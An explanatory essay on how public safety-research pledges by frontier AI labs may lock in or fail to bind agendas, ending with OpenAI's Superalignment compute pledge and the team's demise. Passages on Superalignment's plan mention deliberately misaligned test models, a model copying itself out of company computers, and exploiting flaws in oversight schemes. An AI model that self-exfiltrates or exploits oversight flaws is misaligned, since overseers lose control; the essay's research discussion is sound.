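# Public research commitments by frontier AI labs and their effect on safety research agendas

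## What a public research commitment is and how it could lock in an agenda

Companies that train the most capable AI models sometimes announce safety research plans that include a date, a budget or a named method. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged in *Introducing Superalignment* to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that by 2027 the company wanted to be able to reliably detect most problems in AI models by examining their inner workings.

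Promises like these give outsiders something to hold a company to, but they may also cause agenda lock-in, where a company stays with a research agenda longer than the evidence warrants because it announced that agenda publicly. Nobody knows in advance which lines of research will work, and a company might keep pursuing one that isn't working because stopping would look like failure. The opposite complaint is that the promises bind companies too little. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a review of AI governance arrangements, rates AI companies' voluntary commitments poorly, partly because the companies revise them unilaterally and partly because rivals that spend less on safety can undercut those that keep their word.

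### Labs, compute, alignment and interpretability

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable models of its day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its scarcest resource is compute, the processing power used to train, run and study models. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) divides a lab's compute among three uses: capability research, which produces stronger models; safety research, which makes them less likely to cause harm; and service to customers. All three draw on the same chips, so compute used for safety research can't also earn money from customers or train a better model. Gan reads Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 as showing that paying customers took at most 27% of its compute spending. The remaining 73% or more covers research, model development, internal use and free users. Safety work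 is included in that remainder, but outsiders can't work out its share from figures like these.

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend and not act harmfully on their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, uses the word for the property this work aims to produce, a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. In 2023 the standard techniques relied on people to judge a model's output. OpenAI argued that people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so those techniques will eventually stop working. It used the name Superalignment for the work of aligning such systems and for the team it set up to do it.

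Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by studying its internal computations. It is needed because training produces billions of numbers that nobody chose individually and nobody can read directly, whereas programmers write ordinary software line by line. A model's individual units, called neurons, mostly respond to a mix of unrelated concepts, because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool that splits this mixed activity into many features, each meant to represent one concept. Anthropic used this tool to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. Researchers hope interpretability will work something like a medical scan. A model with a tendency to deceive would presumably hide it in conversation,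 but a good enough examination of its internals might still reveal it.

### Four kinds of commitment

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how AI systems might interact, strictly defines a commitment as an actor binding itself to a course of action, so that going back on it would be impossible or would leave the actor worse off. A blog post can't make it impossible for a lab to change course, so it commits the lab only to the extent that breaking the promise would hurt the lab. That depends a good deal on what the lab promised, and there are four main kinds of promise.

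An input pledge commits resources, such as a share of compute, and leaves the research method open. In 2023, OpenAI wrote next to its 20% figure that it expected its research priorities to "evolve substantially". There is some reason to think that fixing an amount early does little harm. Gan models a regulator who must set constant shares of compute for a period of very fast AI progress before learning how safety research works. The model covers 13 possibilities, which differ in such things as how productive the research is and whether its results carry over to stronger models. Gan then compares the regulator's choice with the best constant shares for someone who knew the answer. In the ten cases where safety compute does not also advance capability, not knowing adds at most 0.28 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. Where safety work does speed up capability, not knowing adds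 7.2 to 10.7 points. These figures come from an assumed scenario and their size is unreliable, but it is plausible that a lab can decide how much to commit to safety research well before it knows which research to do, as long as that research does not also advance capability.

An outcome goal names a result, usually with a date. OpenAI's 2023 announcement also set the goal of solving the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years. Such a goal formally allows any method, but a deadline probably influences the choice, because even a good approach won't help meet a four-year goal if it takes six years to produce results.

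In a commitment to a method, a lab says how it will work. OpenAI, for example, said it would build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good at this research as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of compute. This kind of commitment can fix an agenda most directly, because the lab breaks it by changing its method. An outcome goal can also include a commitment to a method. Anthropic's 2027 goal was for *interpretability* to detect most model problems. If the company found a better way to detect them, such as testing behaviour from the outside, it would have achieved the goal's purpose but still missed the goal.

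The last kind is a conditional rule, in which the lab commits to having protection Y in place if a model can do X, and to delaying the model if that protection is not ready. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example. If a model could advise a malicious novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing a weapon of mass destruction, the lab may release it only in a form that reliably keeps even a determined user from getting such help. The lab might train the model to refuse, use another AI to monitor requests, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge. The rule sets a standard of protection and lets the lab choose how to meet it, unless Y names a specific method.

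Conditional rules still shape the order of work. A lab that expects dangerous capabilities in two years has to staff the protections now, and Anthropic has said that its security, red-teaming and interpretability teams, among others, had to hire much faster for this reason. The rule therefore acts as a forcing function, which means it gets an organisation to do work it would otherwise put off. But according to the Carnegie Endowment's primer, such rules may contain escape clauses that apply when a less careful rival is about to pull ahead, and voluntary rules are unlikely to hold for long against large commercial opportunities. Anthropic replaced binding rules with a public roadmap in 2026.

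### A simple model of switching

Suppose that a lab has announced one research agenda and a better one may have come along. Four quantities matter:

- *a* is the value the lab still expects from the announced agenda.
- *b* is the value it expects from the alternative.
- *s* is the cost of switching in lost work: unfinished experiments, unusable tools, people who have to learn something new.
- *r* is the cost of the reversal itself. It equals *q* × *h*, where *q* is the chance that outsiders notice the change and read it as failure, and *h* is the harm to the lab if they do.

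The lab switches when

*b* − *a* > *s* + *r*.

A lab that had announced nothing would not incur *r*, so it would switch when *b* − *a* > *s*. The announcement therefore changes the lab's decision only when the alternative's advantage, *b* − *a*, is greater than *s* but no greater than *s* + *r*. In that range, the lab stays with the weaker agenda because of its promise.

Suppose *a* = 10, *b* = 16, *s* = 3 and *h* = 8, in arbitrary units. The alternative is better by 6, so a lab without a promise would switch and gain 3 after subtracting *s*. A lab that has made a promise switches only if the alternative is better by more than *s* + *r*. If *q* = 0.5, then *r* = 4 and the threshold is 7, so the lab stays. If *q* = 0.1, then *r* = 0.8 and the threshold is 3.8, so the lab switches. The two cases differ only in how likely outsiders are to take the change badly. The lab's decision changes at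 *q* = 0.375.

The idea has a precedent in political economy. *Policy Gambles* (Majumdar and Mukand, 2004) formally models a government that cares about its reputation with voters and persists with a policy despite public evidence that it has failed. There is also experimental evidence that *h* can be real. *Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2022) found that observers entrusted 29% more money to people who had stuck with a losing course than to those who had given it up.

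The value of *q* seems to depend heavily on the explanation. Levy, McKoy and colleagues, in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), asked Americans to judge a president facing a foreign invasion. Approval was 51% when the president promised to stay out and did so, 29% when the president threatened force and then backed down, and 65% when the president backed down but cited new information. If something similar holds for labs, a well-explained change of agenda could have an *r* of zero or less. The analogy is distant, since the people who judge a lab are mostly researchers, investors and officials, who may be harder or easier to persuade that the new information is real.

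The model is also crude in treating *a* and *b* as numbers the lab knows. In research, evidence usually comes a little at a time, and members of the same team can disagree about whether *b* is larger than *a*. A lab with a high *r* can then put off the decision by asking for one more experiment, which looks much like ordinary caution to outsiders.

### When the same cost protects safety research

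So far we have assumed that the alternative to the promised research is better research, but it might instead be product work, which can be worth more to the firm than to the public. This is a realistic possibility. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article, reports that Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote in posts on leaving in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

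If the safety agenda is still worth 10 and the product work is still worth 16 to the firm, but the product work is worth only 8 to everyone else, the firm makes the same choices as before: it stays with the safety research at *q* = 0.5 and leaves at *q* = 0.1. But the public is now better off if the firm stays. It then keeps research worth 10, whereas if the firm leaves, it gets 8 less the 3 of lost work, which is 5. The same *r* of 4 therefore saves the public 5 units, whereas it wasted 3 when the alternative was better research.

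Whether a high *r* is good or bad therefore depends on what the lab would otherwise do. The kind of commitment also matters a lot. An input pledge makes it harder for the lab to move compute out of safety research, but leaves researchers free to change their methods. A commitment to a method makes it harder to change the method, and may do little to stop a lab from keeping the method's name while it shrinks the team. On this reasoning, someone who worries about both lock-in and empty promises should prefer input pledges, if outsiders can check them. If outsiders can't, *q* is close to zero, and the pledge neither locks the lab in nor protects its safety research.

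### Other reasons to persist

A lab may stick with an announced agenda for reasons unrelated to the announcement. Most obviously, it may estimate *a* to be higher than its critics do, and it may be right. When Amodei and colleagues founded Anthropic, they made mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a model's mechanisms piece by piece, a central part of the company's direction, and the work on language models was under way by 2021. The 2025 goal may have reflected a belief the company had already held for several years.

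Staff skills also raise *s*, because people who have spent years learning one kind of research are worth more doing that than something else. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a deliberate change of agenda but still listed "comparative advantage" among the grounds on which it now picks problems. Choosing problems this way can keep a team fairly close to its earlier work even after its aims change.

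A lab may also have built infrastructure around one method, such as code, datasets and tools. A sensible lab will include the cost of building replacements in *s* but leave out the money already spent, although people often let past spending influence them. Psychologists call the general tendency escalation of commitment. In a study by Dorison and colleagues, decision makers were as likely to escalate in private as in public. This is evidence against the announcement as the cause of persistence, though perhaps not decisive evidence, because the researchers suggest that people may already have absorbed how others would judge them.

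The ideal way to separate *r* from these other factors would be to compare two labs that were identical except that only one had made a public commitment. No such pair exists, so the evidence has to come from what happened after labs made particular commitments.

### Four tests for the cases

Lock-in should be visible when a lab funds an agenda and continues it long after evidence against it arrives. Promises that bind too little should lead to resources that never come or a quick and quiet exit. Four questions help to tell the two apart.

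1. *Did resources match the promise?* An agenda that a lab never properly funded cannot have trapped much of its research. This is often hard to establish. Kahn's sources said that OpenAI's Superalignment team never came near its 20%, and one of them said that nobody had given the team a clear way to count it.

2. *Did contrary evidence arrive?* Without it, persistence is only persistence. A missed deadline is weak evidence here, since a method can be slow and still be the best one available. Results that led the lab's own researchers to doubt the method count for much more.

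3. *How long was it before the lab changed course?* Some delay is reasonable, because *s* is real and a team has to finish or abandon what it has begun. There is no agreed standard for how much. A few months seems unremarkable for a research group, while a delay of years after its own members had lost confidence would be hard to explain by *s* alone.

4. *Did the lab say so openly?* A lab that fears the reversal cost can try to lower *q* by changing course without telling anyone. Silence therefore suggests that the lab cared about its reputation, but also that the promise failed to hold it. An open reversal suggests that the lab expected outsiders to accept its reasons, and what happened to its standing afterwards is some evidence about how large *r* had been.

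## What research on promises and persistence had found in other fields

Researchers have studied why people persist with failing plans for about fifty years, and a smaller literature covers whether people work harder on a plan once others know about it. Most of the experiments used students, so they bear on AI labs only by analogy. They are still useful because they separate the effect of choosing a plan from the effect of telling people about it, which usually occur together when a company announces a research agenda.

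### Escalation of commitment

The best-known experiment is Barry Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), in which 240 business students played a finance executive at a company whose income was falling. Some chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would get an extra $10 million for research and development, and briefly justified the choice in writing. The others read that someone else had chosen. Everyone then saw five years of later results. In half the cases the chosen division had returned to profit while the other kept losing money, and in the other half the results were reversed. The students then decided how to split another $20 million between the two divisions.

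Students who had picked the failing division themselves gave it about $13 million on average. In the other three conditions, the division that had received the first investment got between about $8 million and $9.5 million. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, meaning that people put more into a failing choice to show themselves and others that it had been reasonable.

The students had made no public promise, so this is evidence about the effect of making a choice, not announcing it. If Staw was right, a research director who picked an agenda would be slow to drop it even if the lab had never mentioned it in public, while a successor might find it easier to drop.

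Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, pooled the studies that followed over some 35 years. The combined results supported personal responsibility for the first decision as a cause of escalation, along with money and time already spent, being close to finishing, and threats to the decision maker's ego. These results depend on the quality of the underlying studies, though, and journals have tended to prefer experiments that find an effect.

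Recent attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave a Polish translation of the scenario to 425 people and analysed 365 responses, excluding people who rushed or took far too long. Participants gave more money to divisions that had done well than to those that had done badly, and who had made the first choice had no measurable effect. The sample was about 50% larger than Staw's, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Only 11% of participants split the money evenly, so they did not seem indifferent.

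But Białek and colleagues left out the written justification, partly because writing it might have improved participants' memory of the details. Labs that announce an agenda normally publish their reasons too, so Staw's version is closer to their situation. People may escalate mainly when they have argued for their choice, and the Polish experiment can't rule this out.

Other replications fall in between. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used the standard methods of experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and they had made the investment themselves. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, also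 lists a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt on whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation, and records the outcome as mixed. That mixed result is some reason to doubt that replacing a research director would reliably reduce escalation. Personal responsibility probably makes people escalate in some conditions, but the effect looks smaller and less reliable than Staw's $13 million suggests.

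People may also escalate because they correctly expect others to approve. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner found that observers entrust more money to people who stick with a losing course. An earlier Harvard dissertation by Umphres (2020) describes four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, who rated decision makers as more competent, warm and confident if they escalated after an earlier investment. The pattern reversed when there had been no earlier investment, so the observers seem to have been rewarding consistency rather than spending itself. A manager who understood this could escalate without any self-deception. It is unclear whether AI researchers and investors judge labs in the same way, since they know more about the alternatives than a survey participant does.

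### When telling others reduces effort

*When Intentions Go Public* (Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues, 2009) reported experiments at German universities in which students did less to act on an intention when someone else had noticed it. Many people announce a goal to make themselves stick to it. It is reasonable to expect this to work, because someone who has stated an intention may want to act consistently with it and may expect to have to explain a failure.

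In the first experiment, 49 psychology students wrote down two study intentions for the coming week. The experimenter read some students' intentions in front of them, and told the others that the page was in the questionnaire by mistake and would be thrown away. A week later, students whose intentions had stayed private reported acting on them an average of 2.7 days, compared with 1.9 days for those whose intentions had been read.

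Self-reports are a weak measure, so the second experiment timed how long people worked. Law students who had said they would make the best possible use of educational opportunities could spend about 45 minutes solving criminal cases. They worked for an average of 41.5 minutes if the experimenter had looked at their statement, and 45.7 minutes if not.

The third experiment tested whether the effect depends on how committed people are to their goal. Psychology students said whether they intended to watch recordings of therapy sessions and then got a 40-minute recording, which they could stop at any time. Those most committed to becoming clinical psychologists watched for 28 minutes if the experimenter had noticed their intention and 39 minutes if not. Among aspiring clinical psychologists who were less committed, the two groups differed by 13 seconds.

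Gollwitzer and colleagues explain this by proposing that people collect symbols of an identity they want, such as being a lawyer or a scientist. Hard work is one symbol, and having others recognise your intention to work hard is another that can partly replace it. In a fourth experiment, with 24 law students, those who had told a small group about their career intentions felt more like jurists immediately afterwards. They averaged 4.19 on a scale illustrated with increasingly large pictures of a judge, compared with 3.10 for students who had kept their intentions to themselves.

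These experiments are small. The 11-minute gap comes from only 13 students, and some of the other results barely reach statistical significance. The blogger Mirjam Glessmer (2025) read extensively around the finding for *Does disclosing intention make it less likely that we act on it?* but did not reach an answer. The effect is a real possibility, but it has not been established.

### How both findings can hold

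Staw's students had a fixed $20 million to hand out, so the experiment measured which option they favoured and couldn't show how hard they would have worked on it. Gollwitzer and colleagues measured effort, but their students had no bad results to defend and no rival plan to consider. An early announcement might reduce effort because it brings some of the credit before the work is done, while later bad news makes people defend the choice.

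An organisation could show both effects, putting less into an announced agenda than it would have put into a private one but still refusing to replace it when the results were poor. Outsiders would see a programme that kept its name and goal but got little money. Worries about lock-in and empty promises could then both be justified for the same programme.

The form of the goal probably matters too. The students' intentions were mostly vague, such as taking their reading assignments more seriously, and nobody would hold them to account. Gollwitzer and colleagues suggest that the effect might disappear if people named a specific amount or standard that the audience could check, or if the audience had some power over them. They didn't test either idea. If they are right, a lab that promises a specific share of its compute should be less prone to slacking than one that promises to take safety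 very seriously, as long as somebody can measure the compute.

Another proposal is that people make if-then plans: if situation X comes up, I will do Y. These plans look like the conditional rules in labs' safety policies, but the resemblance is partly superficial. For a person, encountering the situation is supposed to trigger the action more or less automatically. In a lab, somebody first has to declare that the condition has been met, and may have strong reasons not to.

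The identity account is also harder to apply to a company, which has no sense of identity. Its leaders and staff do, and many people join AI labs because they care about safety. A lab may get much of the benefit of a safety programme, in recruits and goodwill, on the day it announces it. That creates a commercial version of the same temptation, whether or not anyone's sense of identity is involved.

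### How promises turn into requirements

None of these experiments followed people for more than about a week, but a research programme can run for a decade. Over that time, an announcement can change the organisation that made it. In *Promising Technology* (1993), the Dutch scholar Harro van Lente studied how this happens.

In van Lente's account, the process starts when researchers see a technical possibility and make promises about it because they need money and allies. If funders and managers accept the promises, they provide resources and tolerate poor early results. But they also write the promises into plans, budgets and milestones, so the researchers then have to do what they said they could do. Any results support further promises, and the cycle repeats.

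Moore's law, which van Lente later analysed with Arie Rip, is a good example. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Chip makers began to plan for that pace, because a firm that expected its rivals to keep up couldn't risk falling behind. Equipment suppliers used the same forecast to work out what their machines would have to do and by when, so Moore's observation became almost a specification for the industry.

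This kind of lock-in can happen without embarrassment or self-justification. Everyone involved may be willing to admit a mistake, but by then the promise has determined whom the organisation hired and what it built. In the switching model, it therefore raises the ordinary cost of switching as well as the damage to reputation. Persistence can also be useful, as when Moore's law helped a whole industry coordinate its investment for decades. Van Lente's evidence consists of case histories, which can show how a promise hardens into a requirement but not how often this happens.

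### Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer project in 1982 as a public ten-year programme. The ministry set up an institute, ICOT, staffed by researchers on loan from the country's big computer makers, and the government spent roughly $400 million. The planners promised computers that would reason from large stores of knowledge, converse in ordinary language and translate between languages.

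They also committed themselves to logic programming, a method in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer derives answers from them. If the computer has a rule defining a grandmother and the facts that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yumi's father, it can work out that Aiko is Yumi's grandmother. The plan called for special hardware that would use many processors at once to make 100 million to 1 billion such inferences per second. Machines of the time could make about 100,000 at best.

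Mass-produced general-purpose processors then improved so quickly that special AI machines lost most of their advantage, and the American market for them collapsed around 1987. Expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying hand-written rules, proved expensive to maintain. Many researchers became interested in neural networks, which learn from data.

ICOT did adapt, but mostly within logic programming. Prolog, the best-known logic language, tries one possibility after another and backs up at dead ends, which is awkward to spread over many processors. In the mid-1980s ICOT moved to a new family of logic languages that ran better in parallel but gave up this automatic search. The change helped with the hardware goal but arguably took the project further from the reasoning applications that had justified it.

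By 1992 ICOT had built parallel machines with up to 512 processors and an operating system to run them. By its own figures, it had passed 100 million inferences per second, but it had not produced the promised systems for conversation and translation. The ministry then gave the software away, and a two-year follow-up project adapted it to run on the ordinary computers that potential users had.

This fits van Lente's account well, because the measurable requirement survived while the purpose behind it was largely lost. It is harder to say how much of this was due to the public promise, since ICOT's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, believed in logic programming before the project began, the institute existed to pursue it, and the budget was for a fixed term. A secret programme with the same director and budget might have done much the same.

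AI labs are less likely than ICOT to persist in this way, because a company can reassign a team within days and always has a profitable alternative use for its compute. The closest parallel would be a lab that built an expensive set of tools around one method and then judged progress by how well those tools worked. A lab could do this without announcing anything, but a published target for the method would make it more likely.

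### Corporate emissions targets that fell due in 2020

Corporate emissions targets are useful evidence of how outsiders treat a company that breaks a public promise, because many firms set them, with dates and numbers attached. The experiments and the Japanese project offer little evidence on this question. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (*Nature Climate Change*, 2025), Jiang, Kim and Lu followed 1,041 firms with targets that ended in 2020, using data from CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental information from companies.

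Of these firms, 88 (just over 8%) missed their targets. Another 320 (31%) "disappeared", meaning that the researchers could find no information about the outcome in 2020 or later. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's summary of the research, counts the remaining 633 firms (61%) as having achieved their targets.

The true failure rate depends on the firms whose targets disappeared. If all of them met their targets, it is about 8%, and if none did, it is 39%. The higher end seems more plausible, since a firm that has met its target has good reason to mention it, but some of these firms may have replaced their targets early or stopped reporting for unrelated reasons. Finnair's target was one that disappeared. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* recounts that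 the airline announced in 2017 that it would cut the intensity of its carbon emissions by some 17% from 2013 levels by 2020. When 2020 came, its financial statements didn't mention the target. By then it had two new ones, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

The media covered the failures of only three of the 88 firms that had openly missed their targets. Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction in the firms' share prices, no significant change in the tone of their media coverage or in their environmental scores, and no significant increase in environmental proposals from shareholders. By contrast, the working-paper version, *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, reports that media sentiment and environmental scores both improved significantly when firms first reported setting the targets.

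A sample of 88 firms could be too small to show a minor penalty, and some investors may have seen the failures coming and adjusted earlier. Also, most of the firms with known outcomes met their targets, even though missing them seems to have brought so little penalty. They may have wanted to cut emissions anyway, or chosen easy targets. The pandemic may also have helped some of them by reducing travel and production in the year the targets fell due.

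The incentive probably carries over to AI labs. A lab can also get favourable coverage for setting a goal with a deadline years before anyone can tell whether it met the goal, and it can replace that goal with a more ambitious one before the deadline arrives. Many outsiders will not check the outcome if they have to search for it.

There are only a few frontier labs, however, and journalists, researchers and former employees watch them closely, so a broken promise by OpenAI is much more likely to make the news than one by a typical company on CDP's list. But outsiders may find it harder to establish that a lab has failed. Firms have standard ways of measuring emissions in tonnes, whereas there is no agreed unit for progress on the core technical problems of alignment. A lab can therefore dispute whether it missed such a goal more easily than an airline can dispute how much fuel it used.

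Emissions targets are also a poor test of lock-in. A firm that drops its target usually does less to cut emissions, which outsiders still want cut, while a lab that drops a research agenda may have found a better one.

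## OpenAI's superalignment pledge, July 2023 to May 2024

People who followed OpenAI's 2023 pledge closely still disagree about how much compute the company promised and who was supposed to get it, even though the pledge included a number and a deadline that make it look easy to check. The team at the centre of the pledge lasted ten months.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, wrote the announcement with Jan Leike, and the two led the team together. They aimed to solve the core technical challenges within four years, by mid-2027. OpenAI pledged to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the same period. The team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and have it do most of the remaining work.

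The team chose four years because it wanted an ambitious deadline that it thought it could still meet, not as a forecast of when superintelligence would arrive. In August 2023 Leike told Wiblin, in an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that nobody knew how much time there was. OpenAI added in a footnote that solving the problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety community that it was solved, which left the judgement partly to people outside the company.

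### The automated alignment researcher

The core of the plan was that people might be able to judge the work of a system about as capable as themselves, and that system could then help them with a smarter one. Leike explained the details in Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview recorded soon after the announcement.

OpenAI would start by giving AI individual research tasks. Leike divided an alignment researcher's work into ordinary engineering, such as coding and running experiments, and the harder work of deciding which experiments are worth running. He expected the rest of the field to automate the engineering anyway, so his team would concentrate on the second part. Each task would be small, such as reading a finished paper and suggesting what to try next, so the system would not need long-term goals of its own. Leike wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks.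 At 99%, the same number of people could get through about a hundred times as much work.

The team would have to align this system before relying on it. Part of the training would use scalable oversight, a family of techniques in which AI helps people evaluate AI. For example, a person may miss bugs in a long program but can usually confirm a bug that an assistant points out. The team also wanted to understand generalization, here meaning how a model trained on tasks people can check behaves on tasks they can't.

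OpenAI would then check the trained model with methods it had not used in training, since a model can learn to pass a test without becoming aligned more broadly. The researchers planned to automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model. They would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to see whether their checks caught them.

Once the automated researcher passed these checks, OpenAI would run it at scale. Leike expected it to start by working out how to align a somewhat better version of itself, rather than superintelligence. That version would do the same for its successor, and so on.

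Filan raised a common objection to the plan. An AI that does useful alignment research has to be creative, able to plan, and good at thinking about how AI systems go wrong, so it might already be dangerous. The team might then have to solve most of the alignment problem before it could trust the assistant. Leike replied that the order in which models acquire skills is an empirical question. His team could measure the dangerous ones, such as a model's ability to copy itself out of the company's computers, and compare them with how much the model helped with research. This answers only part of the objection, because finding flaws in an oversight scheme probably takes much the same skills as exploiting them.

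An automated researcher could also speed up work on making AI more capable. Leike argued that an equal boost to both fields would help alignment more, because far fewer people work on alignment. But AI labour runs on compute, so the benefit to each field would depend on how the lab divided its chips. The 20% pledge was therefore part of the research plan as well as a signal to outsiders.

### What 20% could mean

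Leike told Wiblin that "secured to date" covered all the compute OpenAI had access to or had ordered, but not compute it ordered later. Wiblin passed on a listener's worry that the pledge might end up small next to OpenAI's future compute. Leike thought it was better to compare the pledge with what the company had been spending on alignment, and said the increase was a lot more than threefold.

OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years, which could be far less than a fifth of the compute it used in those years. Suppose, for illustration, that it had secured 100 units by July 2023, and that it used 100 units in the first year of the pledge, 300 in the second, 900 in the third and 2,700 in the fourth. The pledge would amount to 20 units, or 5 a year if spread evenly. That is 5% of the company's compute in the first year but only about 0.2%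 in the fourth. Someone who thought OpenAI had promised a fifth of each year's compute would expect 800 units in total, forty times as much.

The schedule was unclear too. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk of the compute in the fourth. In the same invented units, the possibilities look like this:

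| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 compute, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| A fifth of the 2023 compute, mostly at the end | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |
| A fifth of the 2023 compute, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| A fifth of each year's compute | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 |

OpenAI's wording is consistent with the first three rows but not the last. Those three rows differ by a factor of ten in the first year.

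OpenAI could in good faith leave most of the compute until the end. Some of the chips were still on order, and Leike said none of the existing alignment methods was ready to run at scale. An automated researcher would also need most of its compute after it was built. But compute promised for year four is of little use to a team that may not last that long. The promise also requires little of a company growing this fast, since OpenAI could deliver all 20 units in the final year with about 0.7% of that year's compute.

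Many people understood the pledge to be larger or more specific than it was. Wiblin introduced it as more than 20% of OpenAI's computational resources. Shapira described it as 20% of the company's compute for the Superalignment team in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, an opinion piece published the same month as the announcement. Leike's posts may have encouraged this. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes him as writing "20% of compute is not a small amount".

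### Weak-to-strong generalization

The team's best-known research, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), came out in December 2023. Nobody can yet study how people would supervise a superhuman model, so the paper examined how well small models could supervise large ones.

They first trained a small model on a task using correct answers, and had it label new examples, inevitably with some mistakes. They then trained a much stronger model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their main measure was the share of the gap between the weak supervisor and this ceiling that the student recovered:

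performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied all its supervisor's mistakes would recover none of it.

The student models nearly always did better than the weaker models that supervised them. A plausible reason is that a strong model has already learned a lot about the task from its earlier training, so the labels only have to specify the task. But the results varied a lot between the three kinds of task that Burns and colleagues tried.

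On 22 sets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, the largest student recovered about 25% of the gap when it learned from the smallest supervisor. This rose to nearly 80% when the researchers rewarded the student during training for keeping its own confident answers, even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost nothing, but students closer in size to their supervisors could recover more than 40%.

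The third task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer. It was the closest of the three to real alignment work, because OpenAI used models trained on this task to align its products. It also had the worst results, with students usually recovering about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

The larger plan relied on using each model to help align a slightly stronger one, and Burns and colleagues tested this too. They placed two models of intermediate size between the supervisor and the final student, so that each model trained the next. This helped considerably in chess and slightly on language tasks, but did not help in predicting preferences.

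Burns and colleagues acknowledged limits to the analogy. Their strong models had learned from text by people who were better at these tasks than the weak supervisors, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to bring out. Superhuman knowledge may be harder to bring out because human text contains no examples of it. Future models will also probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, which could make them more likely to copy human mistakes than the strong models were to copy a small model's. The researchers called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in practice.

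Still, Burns and colleagues had turned an abstract worry into an experiment that others could run, and some did. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives mathematical limits on how well the strong model can do. It traces these limits mainly to the quality of the weak model and the training objective, and warns against training the strong model for too long on the weak model's labels. Burns and colleagues had already seen some strong models improve at first, then get worse as they learned the weak model's errors.

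The paper is little evidence of whether OpenAI kept its compute promise, because researchers can use its method with any pair of models, including ones that need little compute. According to one of Kahn's sources, the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas, which therefore don't appear in a count of its publications.

In the same month, OpenAI launched a $10 million grant programme for outside research on aligning superhuman AI, with support from Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Academic labs, non-profits and individual researchers could apply. The programme spread the agenda beyond OpenAI, but it paid out money, and chips were much scarcer than money inside the company.

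### Refused requests and the end of the team

OpenAI set its teams' compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings. Kahn's half-dozen sources said that Superalignment's regular budget was far below what the company had promised and that senior managers routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

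Five of the sources said that access to compute got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman and never returned to work after the reinstatement. By this account, the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute, which suggests that the promise went unmet because of a power struggle. Another source said that the team had been short of compute from the start. If so, OpenAI may never have planned to provide it on the schedule the team expected.

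According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received only around 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. This is well below the 5% it would have received in the first year of the invented example under an even schedule. But it matches the slowest schedule that Kahn's source mentioned, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the literal promise.

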